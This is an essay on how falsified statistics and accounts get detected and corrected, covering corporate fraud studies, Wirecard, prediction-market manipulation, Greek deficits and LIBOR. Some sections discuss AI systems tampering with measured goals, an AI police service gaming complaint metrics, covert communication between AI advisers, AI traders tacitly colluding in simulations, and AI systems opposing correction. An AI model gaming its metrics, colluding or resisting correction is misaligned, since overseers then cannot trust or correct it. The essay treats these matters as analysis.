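The 2009 study covers 216 alleged frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004 at companies with more than $750 million in assets. For each case, the researchers searched about 800 news reports to find out who prompted the exposure. They credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, although the press usually named an employee, Sherron Watkins, as the whistle-blower.

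In 64 cases the company revealed the problem itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Other people exposed the remaining 152, and Business Ethics' *Who Detects Corporate Fraud?* (2010) gives the full breakdown:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17 per cent |
| Short sellers | 15 per cent |
| Financial analysts | 14 per cent |
| Journalists | 13 per cent |
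| Regulators of particular industries | 13 per cent |
| Auditors | 11 per cent |
| SEC | 7 per cent |
| Clients or competitors | 5 per cent |
| Shareholders | 3 per cent |
| Law firms | 3 per cent |

This spread supports the optimist's claim that many kinds of observers contribute. Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes looking for false accounts, together exposed fewer than a fifth of the cases. If any one group had been absent, the others would still have exposed most of the cases. The shares are approximate, because an employee can secretly tip off a journalist, and a short seller has no reason to claim credit. Dyck and colleagues credited short sellers whenever bets against a company had risen far above normal in the three months before the news.

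Employees often come across evidence in the course of their work, while a short seller has to search for it. Financial rewards also encourage reporting. Under American law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Journalists concentrate on big stories, and their share of frauds exposed rises from 13 to 24 per cent when cases are weighted by the resulting fines and settlements.

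Many people who know about a fraud have good reasons to keep quiet. Of the employees who exposed one under their own names, 82 per cent said they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client soon afterwards, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. The employees and auditors who spoke up had all decided it was worth the risk, so those who stayed silent probably expected worse consequences.

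Incentives can change quickly, however. After a new auditing standard in October 2002 gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, the share of cases they exposed rose from 6 to 24 per cent. The Enron scandal had frightened auditors at about the same time, so the standard may explain only part of the rise.

### How long known frauds last

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly asks its members to describe cases they have investigated. For its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, they described 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, but 5 per cent ran for more than five years.

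Most of these cases involved theft. Financial statement fraud, in which someone falsifies the organisation's accounts, is closer to tampering with an indicator. It appeared in only 6 per cent of cases but lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by more senior people also lasted longer, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers, and 23 for owners and executives. People at the top can often overrule whoever is supposed to check them, as Argentina's government did.

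Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit found 15 per cent and management reviews 13 per cent, while no other method found more than 5 per cent. In organisations with a hotline or other formal way to report fraud, the median fraud lasted 11 months, compared with 17 months in those without one. Organisations with these channels may also be better run in other ways, so the channels may not explain the whole difference.

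Frauds exposed by automated transaction monitoring had typically lasted 7 months, compared with 24 months for those the organisation learned about from the police. ACFE recommends active monitoring partly on the basis of such comparisons. But software may find mainly the frauds that leave obvious traces in payment data, while the police hear about those that have already escaped every internal check. The comparison therefore can't show how quickly software would have found the frauds that the police reported.

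Grimes's model of leaks implies that larger groups find it harder to keep a secret. In the ACFE data, the median fraud lasted 12 months whether one, two, or three or more people took part, although groups of three or more stole almost six times as much as people acting alone. Grimes's leak rates are too low to produce a visible difference between one person and three. Also, although each accomplice is a possible informer, accomplices can approve one another's false records, which removes a cross-check.

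The median duration of frauds in the ACFE's reports fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 months in the 2022 edition and has not changed since. People may be detecting fraud sooner, but the median would also fall if long-running frauds had become harder to detect and dropped out of the data. The ACFE records only frauds that its members investigated, so its figures can't show which explanation is right.

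If a third of accounting frauds come to light, half of them within 24 months, only one in six of all frauds comes to light within two years. This is only an illustration, because the 24-month median comes from the ACFE's cases, which involve organisations of all sizes around the world, while the estimate of a third comes from American listed companies. But the median leaves out undetected frauds, so it is a poor guide to how long a new falsehood is likely to last.

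### Economic growth seen from space

Satellites provide data that governments don't control. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared governments' reported GDP with the light their countries gave off at night. Light usually increases as an economy grows, because people build and use more homes, roads and factories.

The method depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in reported GDP that goes with a 1 per cent change in light. Suppose that 10 per cent more light usually goes with 3 per cent more reported GDP in democracies, but 4 per cent more in autocracies. Then either autocracies really produce more growth for the same increase in light, or part of their reported growth is false.

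Martinez found a higher elasticity in autocracies and, using data from 1992 to 2013, estimated that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. At that rate, an economy that grew by 2 per cent would report 2.7 per cent, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of his work, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*

An overstatement of annual growth by 0.7 percentage points is hard to notice in a single year, but if repeated for 20 years it would make the reported economy about 15 per cent larger than the real one.

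An earlier draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) tested whether economic structure, urbanisation, electrification or the quality of statistical offices explained the difference between autocracies and democracies, and found that they did not. Such factors could matter because a country might grow through industries that use little light at night, or extend its electricity grid at an unusual pace. Martinez also found that the gap widened when governments had more to gain from exaggerating, such as before elections, in years of low growth, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid, and it is hard to see why street lighting would follow that pattern.

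Luis Martinez's most useful evidence on redundancy comes from the separate components of GDP. In the Harris School of Public Policy interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he said that autocratic governments avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as international trade. The exaggeration is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, which can't be checked against foreign customs records. Cross-checks therefore seem to deter tampering with the figures they cover, but governments falsify other figures instead, so total GDP can be wrong even if every component that outsiders can check is right.

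The comparison also assumes that democracies report honestly. The economist Ho Fai Chan and colleagues used night lights to look for exaggeration in democracies and found that it tended to come before increases in support for the government. An overstatement of about 1 per cent was associated with a rise of 0.5 per cent in the share of voters who intended to support it. If democracies exaggerate too, the 35 per cent figure measures only how much more autocracies exaggerate, and their true overstatement is larger.

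Night lights are also much better at measuring an average across many countries than at detecting false figures from one government. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* gives the example of China, where light grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1992 to 2006 and official GDP by 9.4 per cent. Countries vary so much that true growth could plausibly have been as high as 7.4 per cent, which would make the official rate about a quarter too high. It could also have been lower, so the method gives good grounds for suspicion but no reliable replacement for the official figure.

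The cross-check also came late. Martinez completed his first version in December 2017, four years after his data ended and 25 years after they began. In an interview with VOA (2022), he said democracies have everyday checks that autocracies largely lack: journalists who scrutinise the figures, opposition legislators who ask questions, and laws that let citizens request official information. Satellites can't replace these checks, because a false growth rate may influence lenders and voters within weeks.

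### New York's crime figures

Police forces in democracies can falsify figures too. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) describes CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures influenced officers' promotion and pay. Clarke, who took this account from a podcast, says that CompStat made cities much safer at first, but that officers later under-reported or misreported many crimes to keep the recorded rate down.

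In one year, New York reported that crime had fallen by 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. If both figures start from the same level, then for every 100 crimes in the earlier period there were now about 60, and the police recorded only 20 of them, or about a third.

Officers also targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to increase recorded police activity. That was gaming rather than tampering, because the activity took place.

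As in many of the corporate cases, insiders supplied the evidence. Residents would have found the exaggeration hard to detect, because crime really had fallen and their streets probably felt safer. The reported figure overstated the improvement but, unlike the figure in Hobson's example, got its direction right. Clarke gives no dates for the misreporting or its discovery, so we can't tell from his account how long detection took.

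### Would AI systems be as easy to catch?

Clarke generalized from CompStat that anyone who tampers with a measurement inside most human institutions is likely to get caught eventually, because people can understand those institutions at least partly. AI systems built with machine learning are hard to understand, so he thought tampering by them might be harder to catch. He added that human institutions have other ways to correct themselves, including checks and balances and common sense, which AI systems pursuing easily measured goals might lack.

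Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that such systems are "way more interpretable than humans". Researchers can examine every number inside an AI system but can't examine a police officer's brain in the same way. He argued that replacing individual workers with AI systems shouldn't make an institution much harder to understand. He accepted that a single AI system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution was. But he thought that in Christiano's scenario, AI would mostly be replacing individuals while people could still prevent the failure.

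Another reader, Ofer, doubted that access to an AI system's inner workings was the right comparison. It is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a particular post, because the editor can answer questions and other editors can say whether the answers make sense. Ofer also worried that AI systems, such as one advising a chief executive and another advising the regulator, might influence each other through channels that people wouldn't recognise as communication. Shah thought this unlikely, because developers would probably train such systems to communicate in ordinary language.

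Clarke had been imagining AI systems that replace entire institutions, but he conceded Shah's main point that Christiano's scenario was closer to replacing individual people. He still doubted that an institution would keep its familiar structure once AI systems filled its jobs. Human organisations have junior and senior posts partly because people need years to learn, whereas an AI "CEO" could copy itself into the intern's job. If a less understandable arrangement worked better, competition would push organisations towards it. Shah agreed that this could happen, but he still expected organisations of roughly human-level AI systems to divide their work into separate parts that people could follow. He called his reasoning for this "not a particularly strong argument".

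The studies of fraud suggest that Clarke and Shah compared only part of what matters. Many frauds came to light because someone who worked at the company, or dealt with it regularly, saw something wrong and reported it. Investigators didn't catch executives by understanding their brains, and they often didn't begin by understanding the company. An AI system that records crimes might be easier to examine than the police officer it replaces. But someone with access and a reason to look has to examine it, and in New York the officers themselves said the figures were wrong.

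Clarke's post also gives an example where little would look wrong from outside. An AI police service that had to minimise complaints by the end of each day might give better protection to people who didn't complain. Residents would soon learn to keep quiet, and nobody would have to alter a record. A human police force could adopt the same policy, but it would have to tell its officers whom to protect, and any of them could then tell a reporter.

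## Do markets expose false figures?

Someone who discovers that a figure is false can tell a reporter, but may earn more by trading on the discovery. Suppose a company overstates its sales. A supplier knows that the company's orders have shrunk, a former clerk remembers odd invoices, and a competitor can't find the customers the company claims to have. None of them can prove fraud, but if they all sell the company's shares, the price falls, which anyone can see. The price then reflects knowledge that no single person has, and the sellers make money if they are right.

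Real markets often combine scattered knowledge well. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) cites research showing that prices in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, forecast outcomes at least as well as methods such as expert polls. The laboratory evidence is less secure. In 1988 the economists Plott and Sunder reported that traders who each knew part of the answer could arrive at a price that reflected all of it. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports that a much larger attempt to repeat their key findings largely failed. The result did appear when the researchers changed the market's rules, so a market's design affects how much its prices reveal.

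### Why prices must stay partly wrong

Investigating a company costs money, and the investigator has to earn it back. One way is to sell short, by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later for less. Suppose a company's shares trade at €100 but would be worth €60 if everyone knew the truth about its accounts. An investigation costs €2 million, and an investor can sell 100,000 shares short before the price moves. At €100, the investor gains €40 a share, or €4 million, and keeps €2 million after costs. If other investors have already pushed the price down to €80, the gain is €2 million, which only just covers the cost. Nobody would profit from starting another investigation, although the price is still €20 too high.

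A falsifier who inflates the price by only €15 is safe from such an investor. Larger falsehoods can also be safe, because the investor doesn't know in advance whether the accounts are false. If there is a one-in-four chance that they are, and that the price is therefore inflated by €100, the investor's expected gain is €1 million, half the cost of finding out.

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz model a market in which some traders pay to learn something about a share's future return, while others only watch the price. The watchers can't learn everything from the price, because it also moves when the supply of shares changes for unrelated reasons. As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it and paying brings less advantage. Traders stop joining the informed group when both groups do equally well.

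If prices did not also move for unrelated reasons, traders could learn everything investigators had found from the price, so nobody would pay to investigate. But prices would then contain none of that information, and someone could profit by investigating, so neither situation could last. Investigators can therefore profit only if prices stay partly wrong.

The model also gives the size of the remaining error. The share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price fails to reveal is

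(e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where c is the cost of the information and a measures how much traders dislike risk. The quality of the information, n, is the variation in returns that an investigator can predict divided by the variation that nobody can. If n is 1 and 2ac is 0.1, about 11 per cent of the knowledge stays hidden. If the information costs four times as much, 49 per cent stays hidden. At seven times the original cost, nobody pays and the price reveals none of it.

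The amount of unrelated trading doesn't affect how accurate prices are in the model. More of it hides informed trades better, but that makes them more profitable and attracts more informed traders, and the two effects cancel. The cost of information does matter, so AI systems that can read thousands of company reports cheaply should make prices more accurate. But in the model, the information traders buy is always true. If the reports are false and the AI systems treat them as true, cheaper reading will move prices closer to the false figures.

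### What the market knew about Wirecard

Wirecard processed electronic payments and belonged to the DAX, an index of Germany's 30 largest and most actively traded shares. On 30 January 2019 its shares opened at €167. Over the next two weeks, press reports included a claim that staff at a Singapore subsidiary had manipulated accounts to overstate turnover. Short selling increased sharply, and by 15 February the price had fallen about 40 per cent, to about €99.

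Suppose investors thought the shares were worth €167 if the accounts were honest and nothing if they were false. A price of €99 would then mean they saw about a 41 per cent chance that the accounts were false. Real investors' beliefs were more complicated, but many clearly took the reports seriously.

The German financial regulator, BaFin, saw the fall as the problem. Its *General Administrative Act of the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority* (2019), issued on 18 February, banned investors from opening or increasing net short positions in Wirecard for two months. BaFin cited earlier "short attacks" on the company in 2008 and 2016, and warned that further falls could damage confidence in German markets. It had never used this power before, according to *BaFin publishes short selling ban in Wirecard AG* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

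The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, approved the ban the same day. Its *Opinion of the European Securities and Markets Authority* (2019) argued that the timing of the press reports, the short selling and the price falls raised reasonable questions about coordinated manipulation. Munich prosecutors had begun investigating possible market manipulation and confirmed that they were not investigating Wirecard.

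ESMA considered the price fall a threat to orderly markets only if real information about Wirecard had not caused it. The ban therefore protected investors if the press reports were false and a fraud if they were true, but ESMA's opinion did not assess whether they were true. The regulators were in much the same position as the uninformed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, who see a price move but can't tell why.

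On 22 June 2020, nearly 17 months after its share price began to fall, Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts, where a third party holds the money, was missing. Three days later the European Commission asked ESMA to examine the events that led to the company's collapse.

The resulting review, ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), describes how those responsible for checking Wirecard's accounts missed warnings or were slow to act on them. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, had first responsibility for examining listed companies' accounts. It examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts but did not select those for the next three years, because it missed signals in the international press. Its staff looked for risks mainly through media such as German newspapers, company announcements and Google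 alerts.

BaFin could ask FREP to examine a company's accounts and, in some circumstances, take over the examination. BaFin's accounting team sometimes didn't know about relevant articles, even when Wirecard's share price had dropped sharply after they appeared. BaFin did ask FREP to examine the accounts for the first half of 2018. Early in 2019 the press also questioned whether revenue from Wirecard's third-party business, which relied on outside partners, existed, but the examination did not cover this business until October. ESMA also found that some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities.

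The ban can explain only part of the delay. It didn't apply to existing short positions, and shareholders could still sell. It also expired on 18 April 2019, according to BaFin's *Wirecard AG* (2019), 14 months before the company admitted the money was missing.

The official response probably also gave investors a reason to doubt the press reports, because prosecutors were investigating Wirecard's critics for possible manipulation rather than investigating Wirecard. Short sellers also had to bear any losses until the fraud was exposed. Anyone who sold short at €99 would have lost €50 a share if the price had risen to €149, even if they were right about the fraud. Ordinary traders could not ask to see the escrow accounts. Even after the 40 per cent fall, investors valued Wirecard at €12.6 billion.

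The market supplied notice early, which is one of the four conditions for protection, but the people with power to act did not believe the warning. The German politician Sven Giegold objected that ESMA's review was too narrow because it left out the short-selling ban and the charges BaFin had brought against Financial Times journalists. ESMA itself had approved the ban. According to Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke*, ESMA later judged the reform of BaFin a success overall but still wanted stricter disclosure of BaFin employees' securities trades.

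### Can a manipulator keep a price wrong?

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, was wrong to suspect short sellers of manipulating Wirecard's share price, but people do try to manipulate prices. A government that wanted its false growth figures to look credible might secretly buy its own bonds, or bet on good news in a prediction market. If other traders quickly push prices back, the attempt only costs the government money.

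In a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006), manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. The other traders expected the manipulators' offers to be biased and adjusted the prices at which they would trade. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which manipulation can improve accuracy. If other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants, manipulation makes informed trading more profitable, so more people become informed. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the extra noise also attracts informed traders but leaves accuracy unchanged.

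However, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), another paper Porter co-authored, presents experimental evidence against the view that these markets withstand manipulation.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested this outside the laboratory, using 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users bet on topics such as elections, wars, AI and inflation. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. In one group they bet "yes" until the price, which represents the probability of the event, rose by 5 percentage points. In another they bet "no" until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third group alone.

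| Time after the bets | Average gap between "yes" and "no" markets |
|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders therefore undid less than half of the change within two months. The bets were also cheap, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

At the time, Manifold users could redeem their winnings only as donations to charity, so the researchers repeated the test in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank again but was still there six days later, when they last had a full set of prices.

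Their model gives two reasons why traders might not restore the original price. Traders who think the new price is wrong have limited money and don't want to risk all of it. In a simulation with 11 traders of widely differing opinions, the price returned only about 40 per cent of the way. Traders may also take the price as evidence:

new belief = λ × market price + (1 − λ) × old belief

If λ is 0.2, someone who believed an event had a 50 per cent chance and sees the price jump to 55 per cent moves a fifth of the way, to 51 per cent. If λ is 1, everyone accepts the new price, and it never returns to its earlier level.

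Traders with another source should depend less on the price. About 9 per cent of the questions also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting website. In the markets for those questions, traders undid 47 per cent of the change within a week, compared with 23 per cent in the other markets. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, and the questions on Metaculus may have differed in other ways. Prices also recovered faster in markets with more traders, where 33 per cent of the change was undone, compared with 17 per cent in markets with fewer.

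The experiments reached different results partly because the traders were in different situations. In the 2006 laboratory market, people knew that some traders wanted to distort the price. On Manifold, a small bet from a stranger could plausibly have reflected real knowledge. In an earlier field test, the economist Colin Camerer placed bets on random horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Races happen often, so bettors probably agreed more closely about what the odds should be.

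The laboratory experiment measured whether prices were accurate, while the Manifold experiment measured whether a change lasted. A distortion can last for months and barely affect average accuracy. After 60 days, a typical price in Manifold's "yes" or "no" group was still about 2.8 points from where it would otherwise have been. If the original probabilities were right, this adds less than 0.001 to the average squared error of the forecasts, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

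A manipulator who cares about one decision may need more than a 5-point change. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that repeated bets of varying size could move prices further, while one very large bet might look suspicious and have little lasting effect. They tested neither idea. Their model predicts that a change of a given size would last longer in a market with much more money in it, because reversing it would cost more.

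Even a failed manipulation can do harm if people hear about it. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had experimental subjects act as managers who made decisions using market prices. When manipulators were present, the managers underused the information in prices. Suspicion of manipulation also led to worse decisions when nobody was manipulating the market. BaFin made a similar mistake in 2019 when it treated a justified fall in Wirecard's price as a possible attack.

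### When AI systems do the trading

AI traders might keep information out of prices even when they have it. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at €100 is worth only €60, and the price falls €2 for every 100 shares they sell. For simplicity, assume they sell all their shares at the final price.

| Shares sold by each trader | Final price | Profit for each trader |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | €80 | €10,000 and €10,000 |
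| 750 and 500 | €75 | €11,250 and €7,500 |
| 750 and 750 | €70 | €7,500 and €7,500 |

Each trader gains by selling more while the other holds back, but both lose if they both do. Competition therefore pushes the price to €70. If the traders cooperate, the price stays at €80 and everyone else learns less about the true value from it.

The economists Dou, Goldstein and Ji used simulations to study whether AI traders that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) would learn to hold back without anyone telling them to. According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the traders reacted too weakly to their information and earned more than they would have in competition, even though they made no agreement and did not communicate. Prices became less informative, and trading became harder for others.

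The simulated traders reached this outcome in two ways. In some markets, they learned to punish a trader who sold too aggressively, for example by selling aggressively themselves until the extra profit disappeared. This worked only when prices were not too efficient and the informed traders' advantage was not too large. In others, they cooperated by accident because they shared a bias in how they learned, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". For example, after a few unlucky losses, every trader might learn to avoid large trades, even when they would be profitable. This kind of collusion persisted even in efficient markets.

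Simulated collusion doesn't prove that AI traders collude on real exchanges. In the simulation, market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell, set prices by a fixed rule. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) points out that in most modern markets any trader can act as a market maker as part of a strategy. A human trader or a different kind of AI system that found the same information could also break the pattern by selling aggressively. This protection depends on someone outside the colluding group having the information and enough money.

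Shared mistakes could be a bigger problem for the argument that markets expose false figures. Market rules can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, but this reasoning assumes that the traders' errors are independent. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that AI agents trained on similar data, or running on the same model, may share their errors. If half the investors in a company rely on copies of one model, and that model can't detect a certain kind of false invoice, their trades will support the false price. A sceptic who sells short would have to bet against all of them and might run out of money before the price falls.

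Bots that try to exploit mispricing already accounted for a large part of the trading on Manifold during the experiment, yet the false prices lasted for weeks. Those bots date from 2023 and 2024, so more capable agents might do better. They would still need some reason to think that a price was wrong, and a 5-point change in the probability of a war is little evidence of that.

### What settles the bet

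A prediction market also needs someone to decide who won. On Manifold, the users who create the markets settle most of them. Other markets rely on a published figure, so even perfectly informed traders will try to predict that figure rather than the facts behind it. Suppose real inflation is 25 per cent, but traders know that the statistics office will publish 10 per cent regardless of actual prices. If a market asks whether official inflation will be below 12 per cent, they will bet heavily on "yes". The market price will be an excellent forecast of the official figure but will give no sign of the real rate. Argentina's bonds similarly paid out according to an index that investors knew was false.

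Shares are different because no official body announces their value. A company can publish false profits for years, but eventually it has to pay employees, lenders and suppliers with real money. A short seller who doubts the accounts can therefore profit without any official admitting they were false, although the wait may be long and expensive.

Traders could reveal false inflation figures if they had two contracts, one settled by the official index and one by an independent index of shop prices. If the official contract implied 10 per cent inflation and the independent one 25 per cent, anybody could see the gap. But the independent index would need protection too, because everyone with money on the contract would have a reason to tamper with it. The banks that supplied the figures for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, had such a reason because their own traders held contracts settled by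 it.

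## Why can tampering continue after it is exposed?

Within months of the takeover of their statistics office, Argentines could learn roughly how fast prices were rising, but the false index lasted almost nine years. Anyone with good evidence can show that a figure is false, but correcting it takes power over the people who publish it, or over the laws and contracts that refer to it. In Greece, the government that reported false budget figures was also the one that had to correct them. With LIBOR, regulators had power over the banks but also had to deal with contracts that millions of other people had signed.

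### Greece's budget deficits

EU governments report their deficits, the amounts by which they spend more than they collect, and are supposed to keep them below 3 per cent of GDP. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, publishes the figures and can attach a public reservation if it doubts them. It did this for Greece in March 2004. Six months later, after an election had brought in a new government that ordered an audit, Greece revised four years of figures. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) gives the results:

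| Year | Deficit reported in March 2004 | Deficit reported in September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.0 per cent of GDP | 4.1 per cent |
| 2001 | 1.4 per cent | 3.7 per cent |
| 2002 | 1.4 per cent | 3.7 per cent |
| 2003 | 1.7 per cent | 4.6 per cent |

The corrections moved all four figures from within the EU limit to above it. In each of the first three years, the largest correction added military spending that Greece had left out.

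The Commission then asked for stronger powers for Eurostat, but the member governments, whose figures Eurostat would be checking, agreed to only some of them. Eurostat could make special visits only where it saw substantial risks, had to keep to statistical matters, and was expected to deal with the offices that had reported the figures. It used these powers on Greece more than on any other country, with ten visits after 2004 and five reservations between 2005 and 2009. It also agreed on a detailed improvement plan with the Greek authorities. The Commission later concluded that even full compliance with the plan would not have prevented "deliberate misreporting" in 2009.

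In April 2009, Greece reported a 2008 deficit of 5.0 per cent of GDP, and Eurostat accepted it. Greece sent new figures on 2 October, two days before an election that the government lost, and a different set on 21 October. The second set put the 2008 deficit at 7.7 per cent and raised the forecast for 2009 from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent. Part of the increase in the forecast was real, because the economic crisis and election-year overspending had enlarged the deficit. Eurostat issued another reservation, which was still in force when the Council of the EU (2010) reviewed Greece's budget plans in February.

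The estimate of Greece's 2009 deficit kept rising. In April 2010, ForexLive reported that Eurostat had put it at 13.6 per cent, up from an earlier 12.7. That November, Greece sent Eurostat a figure of 15.4 per cent.

According to the European Commission, years of suspicion about Greece's deficit figures achieved little because EU rules assumed that governments would report in good faith and made no provision for fraud. Eurostat depended on data that the Greek authorities compiled, and its power to check data from bodies outside the official statistical system was "almost nil". One such body, Greece's finance ministry, supplied much of the deficit data. Officials sometimes passed on figures by phone and kept no written record. Eurostat could therefore refuse to vouch for a figure, but it could not inspect the ministry's books to find the correct one.

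Both large corrections came soon after a change of government, and so did the end of Argentina's false index. A government that published a false figure has to admit it lied in order to correct it, while a new government can blame its predecessor.

Later still, *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch et al., 2011) tested Greece's figures against Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of naturally occurring numbers. About 30 per cent of such numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. One reason is that a quantity growing at a steady rate takes much longer to grow from 100 to 200 than from 900 to 1,000. People who invent numbers often get these proportions wrong. Among euro countries, Greece's data departed furthest from the expected pattern.

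The test needs only published figures, so a government can't block it by withholding its records. But some country has to rank last even if all of them are honest, and data can depart from the pattern for innocent reasons. The test can't identify which figure is false or what the true figure is. It may also miss a government that leaves out a whole category of spending, since the remaining numbers can be genuine. The test is therefore an easy way to decide which country's accounts to inspect first. That would have been of limited use to Eurostat, which already suspected Greece and lacked the power to inspect.

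### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, became head of Greece's new statistical authority, ELSTAT, in August 2010. bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) credits him with showing that the 2009 deficit was 15.4 per cent of GDP. The EU supported his figures and methods.

Greek authorities opened a criminal investigation into Andreas Georgiou in September 2011 and filed charges in 2013, according to Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of 'Violation of Duty' Case*. One accusation was that he had inflated the deficit. Kathimerini's *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025), an opinion article, says that people in the New Democracy party, which had governed until October 2009, thought the higher figure had pushed Greece deeper into austerity. But the deficit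 estimate had already risen from 3.7 to 13.6 per cent before he took office, so he could have been responsible for at most 1.8 points of the total 11.7-point increase. Greece's Supreme Court twice annulled his acquittal on this charge, and the American Statistical Association (2018) protested. Judges cleared him for a third time in 2019.

A separate charge was that Georgiou had released the deficit figures without asking ELSTAT's board to vote on them. Such a vote could have let the board choose a smaller deficit. Three judges unanimously acquitted him in December 2016, but another court convicted him in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2018, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece's Georgiou* (2021). The International Statistical Institute (2025) said he had followed the principle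 of professional independence in the European code for official statistics.

A Greek court also convicted Georgiou of simple slander, an offence that can cover true statements if they damage someone's reputation. The Supreme Court annulled the decision upholding that conviction in May 2023, according to Amstat News' *Greek Government Withdraws Challenge, Removing Obstacle for Georgiou* (2023). Two months earlier, the European Court of Human Rights had found that Greece denied him a fair trial on the charge about the board vote. The Supreme Court reopened the board vote case in 2025 and has now annulled that conviction too, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (14 September 2026).

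The corrected deficit figure therefore stood, but the man responsible for it spent 15 years under investigation, on trial or appealing. His case may have deterred statisticians elsewhere from correcting convenient figures, though nobody can count how many.

### LIBOR and the contracts that relied on it

LIBOR was an average of the interest rates that large banks said they would have to pay to borrow from one another. In 2008, sixteen banks submitted rates for US dollar loans every working day. The calculation left out the four highest and four lowest rates and averaged the remaining eight.

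Leaving out the highest and lowest rates protected the average fairly well against a single liar. Suppose the sixteen honest rates run from 5.00 to 5.15 per cent in steps of 0.01, so that the middle eight average 5.075 per cent. If the bank that should submit 5.11 submits 4.90 instead, the calculation discards its rate, but the next rate below the old middle group moves into it and the average falls to 5.065. On contracts worth $100 billion, that difference of 0.01 percentage points comes to $10 million a year. If all sixteen banks understate their rates by 0.3 points, the average falls by the full 0.3, even with the extremes left out.

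Banks had both kinds of motive. Some traders asked the colleagues who submitted their bank's rates to nudge them up or down, so that the traders could profit on contracts settled by LIBOR. During the financial crisis, banks also shared a reason to submit low rates, because a bank that reported higher borrowing costs than its rivals looked as if it might be in trouble.

In *Study Casts Doubt on Key Rate* (Wall Street Journal, May 2008), Mollenkamp and Whitehouse compared the borrowing rates banks submitted with the cost of insuring each bank's debts against default. Both should be higher for riskier banks, but several banks' submitted rates looked too low. This was good evidence but not proof, because the insurance market was also in turmoil and banks were making so few of these loans that nobody could be sure of the right rate.

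The first large settlement came four years later, in June 2012, when Barclays agreed to pay British and American authorities about £290 million. UBS agreed that December to pay regulators in several countries about $1.5 billion.

The benchmark itself lasted much longer. *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR*, which the British government commissioned in 2012, estimated that contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it. Many were mortgages, company loans and swaps that would run for years, and often they named no suitable substitute. Abolishing LIBOR overnight would have left the parties arguing about what they owed, so the review recommended reforming it. In 2017 the British regulator said it would no longer persuade or compel banks to submit rates after 2021. Most versions of LIBOR ended in December 2021, and banks stopped submitting the main dollar rates in June 2023, 15 years after the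 Journal's analysis. Britain had regulated the submissions since 2013, so for most of that time the problem was replacing a discredited benchmark rather than stopping a fraud.

### Why societies keep bad measures

Clarke's 2020 post on *What failure looks like* describes five mechanisms that could keep people using AI systems that pursue bad proxies, even after the damage became apparent. Short-term incentives, regulatory capture and ambiguity can delay a remedy, while dependence on the systems and opposition from them could make the failure permanent. The first four mechanisms also help explain what happened in Greece and with LIBOR, although Clarke was not writing about falsified statistics.

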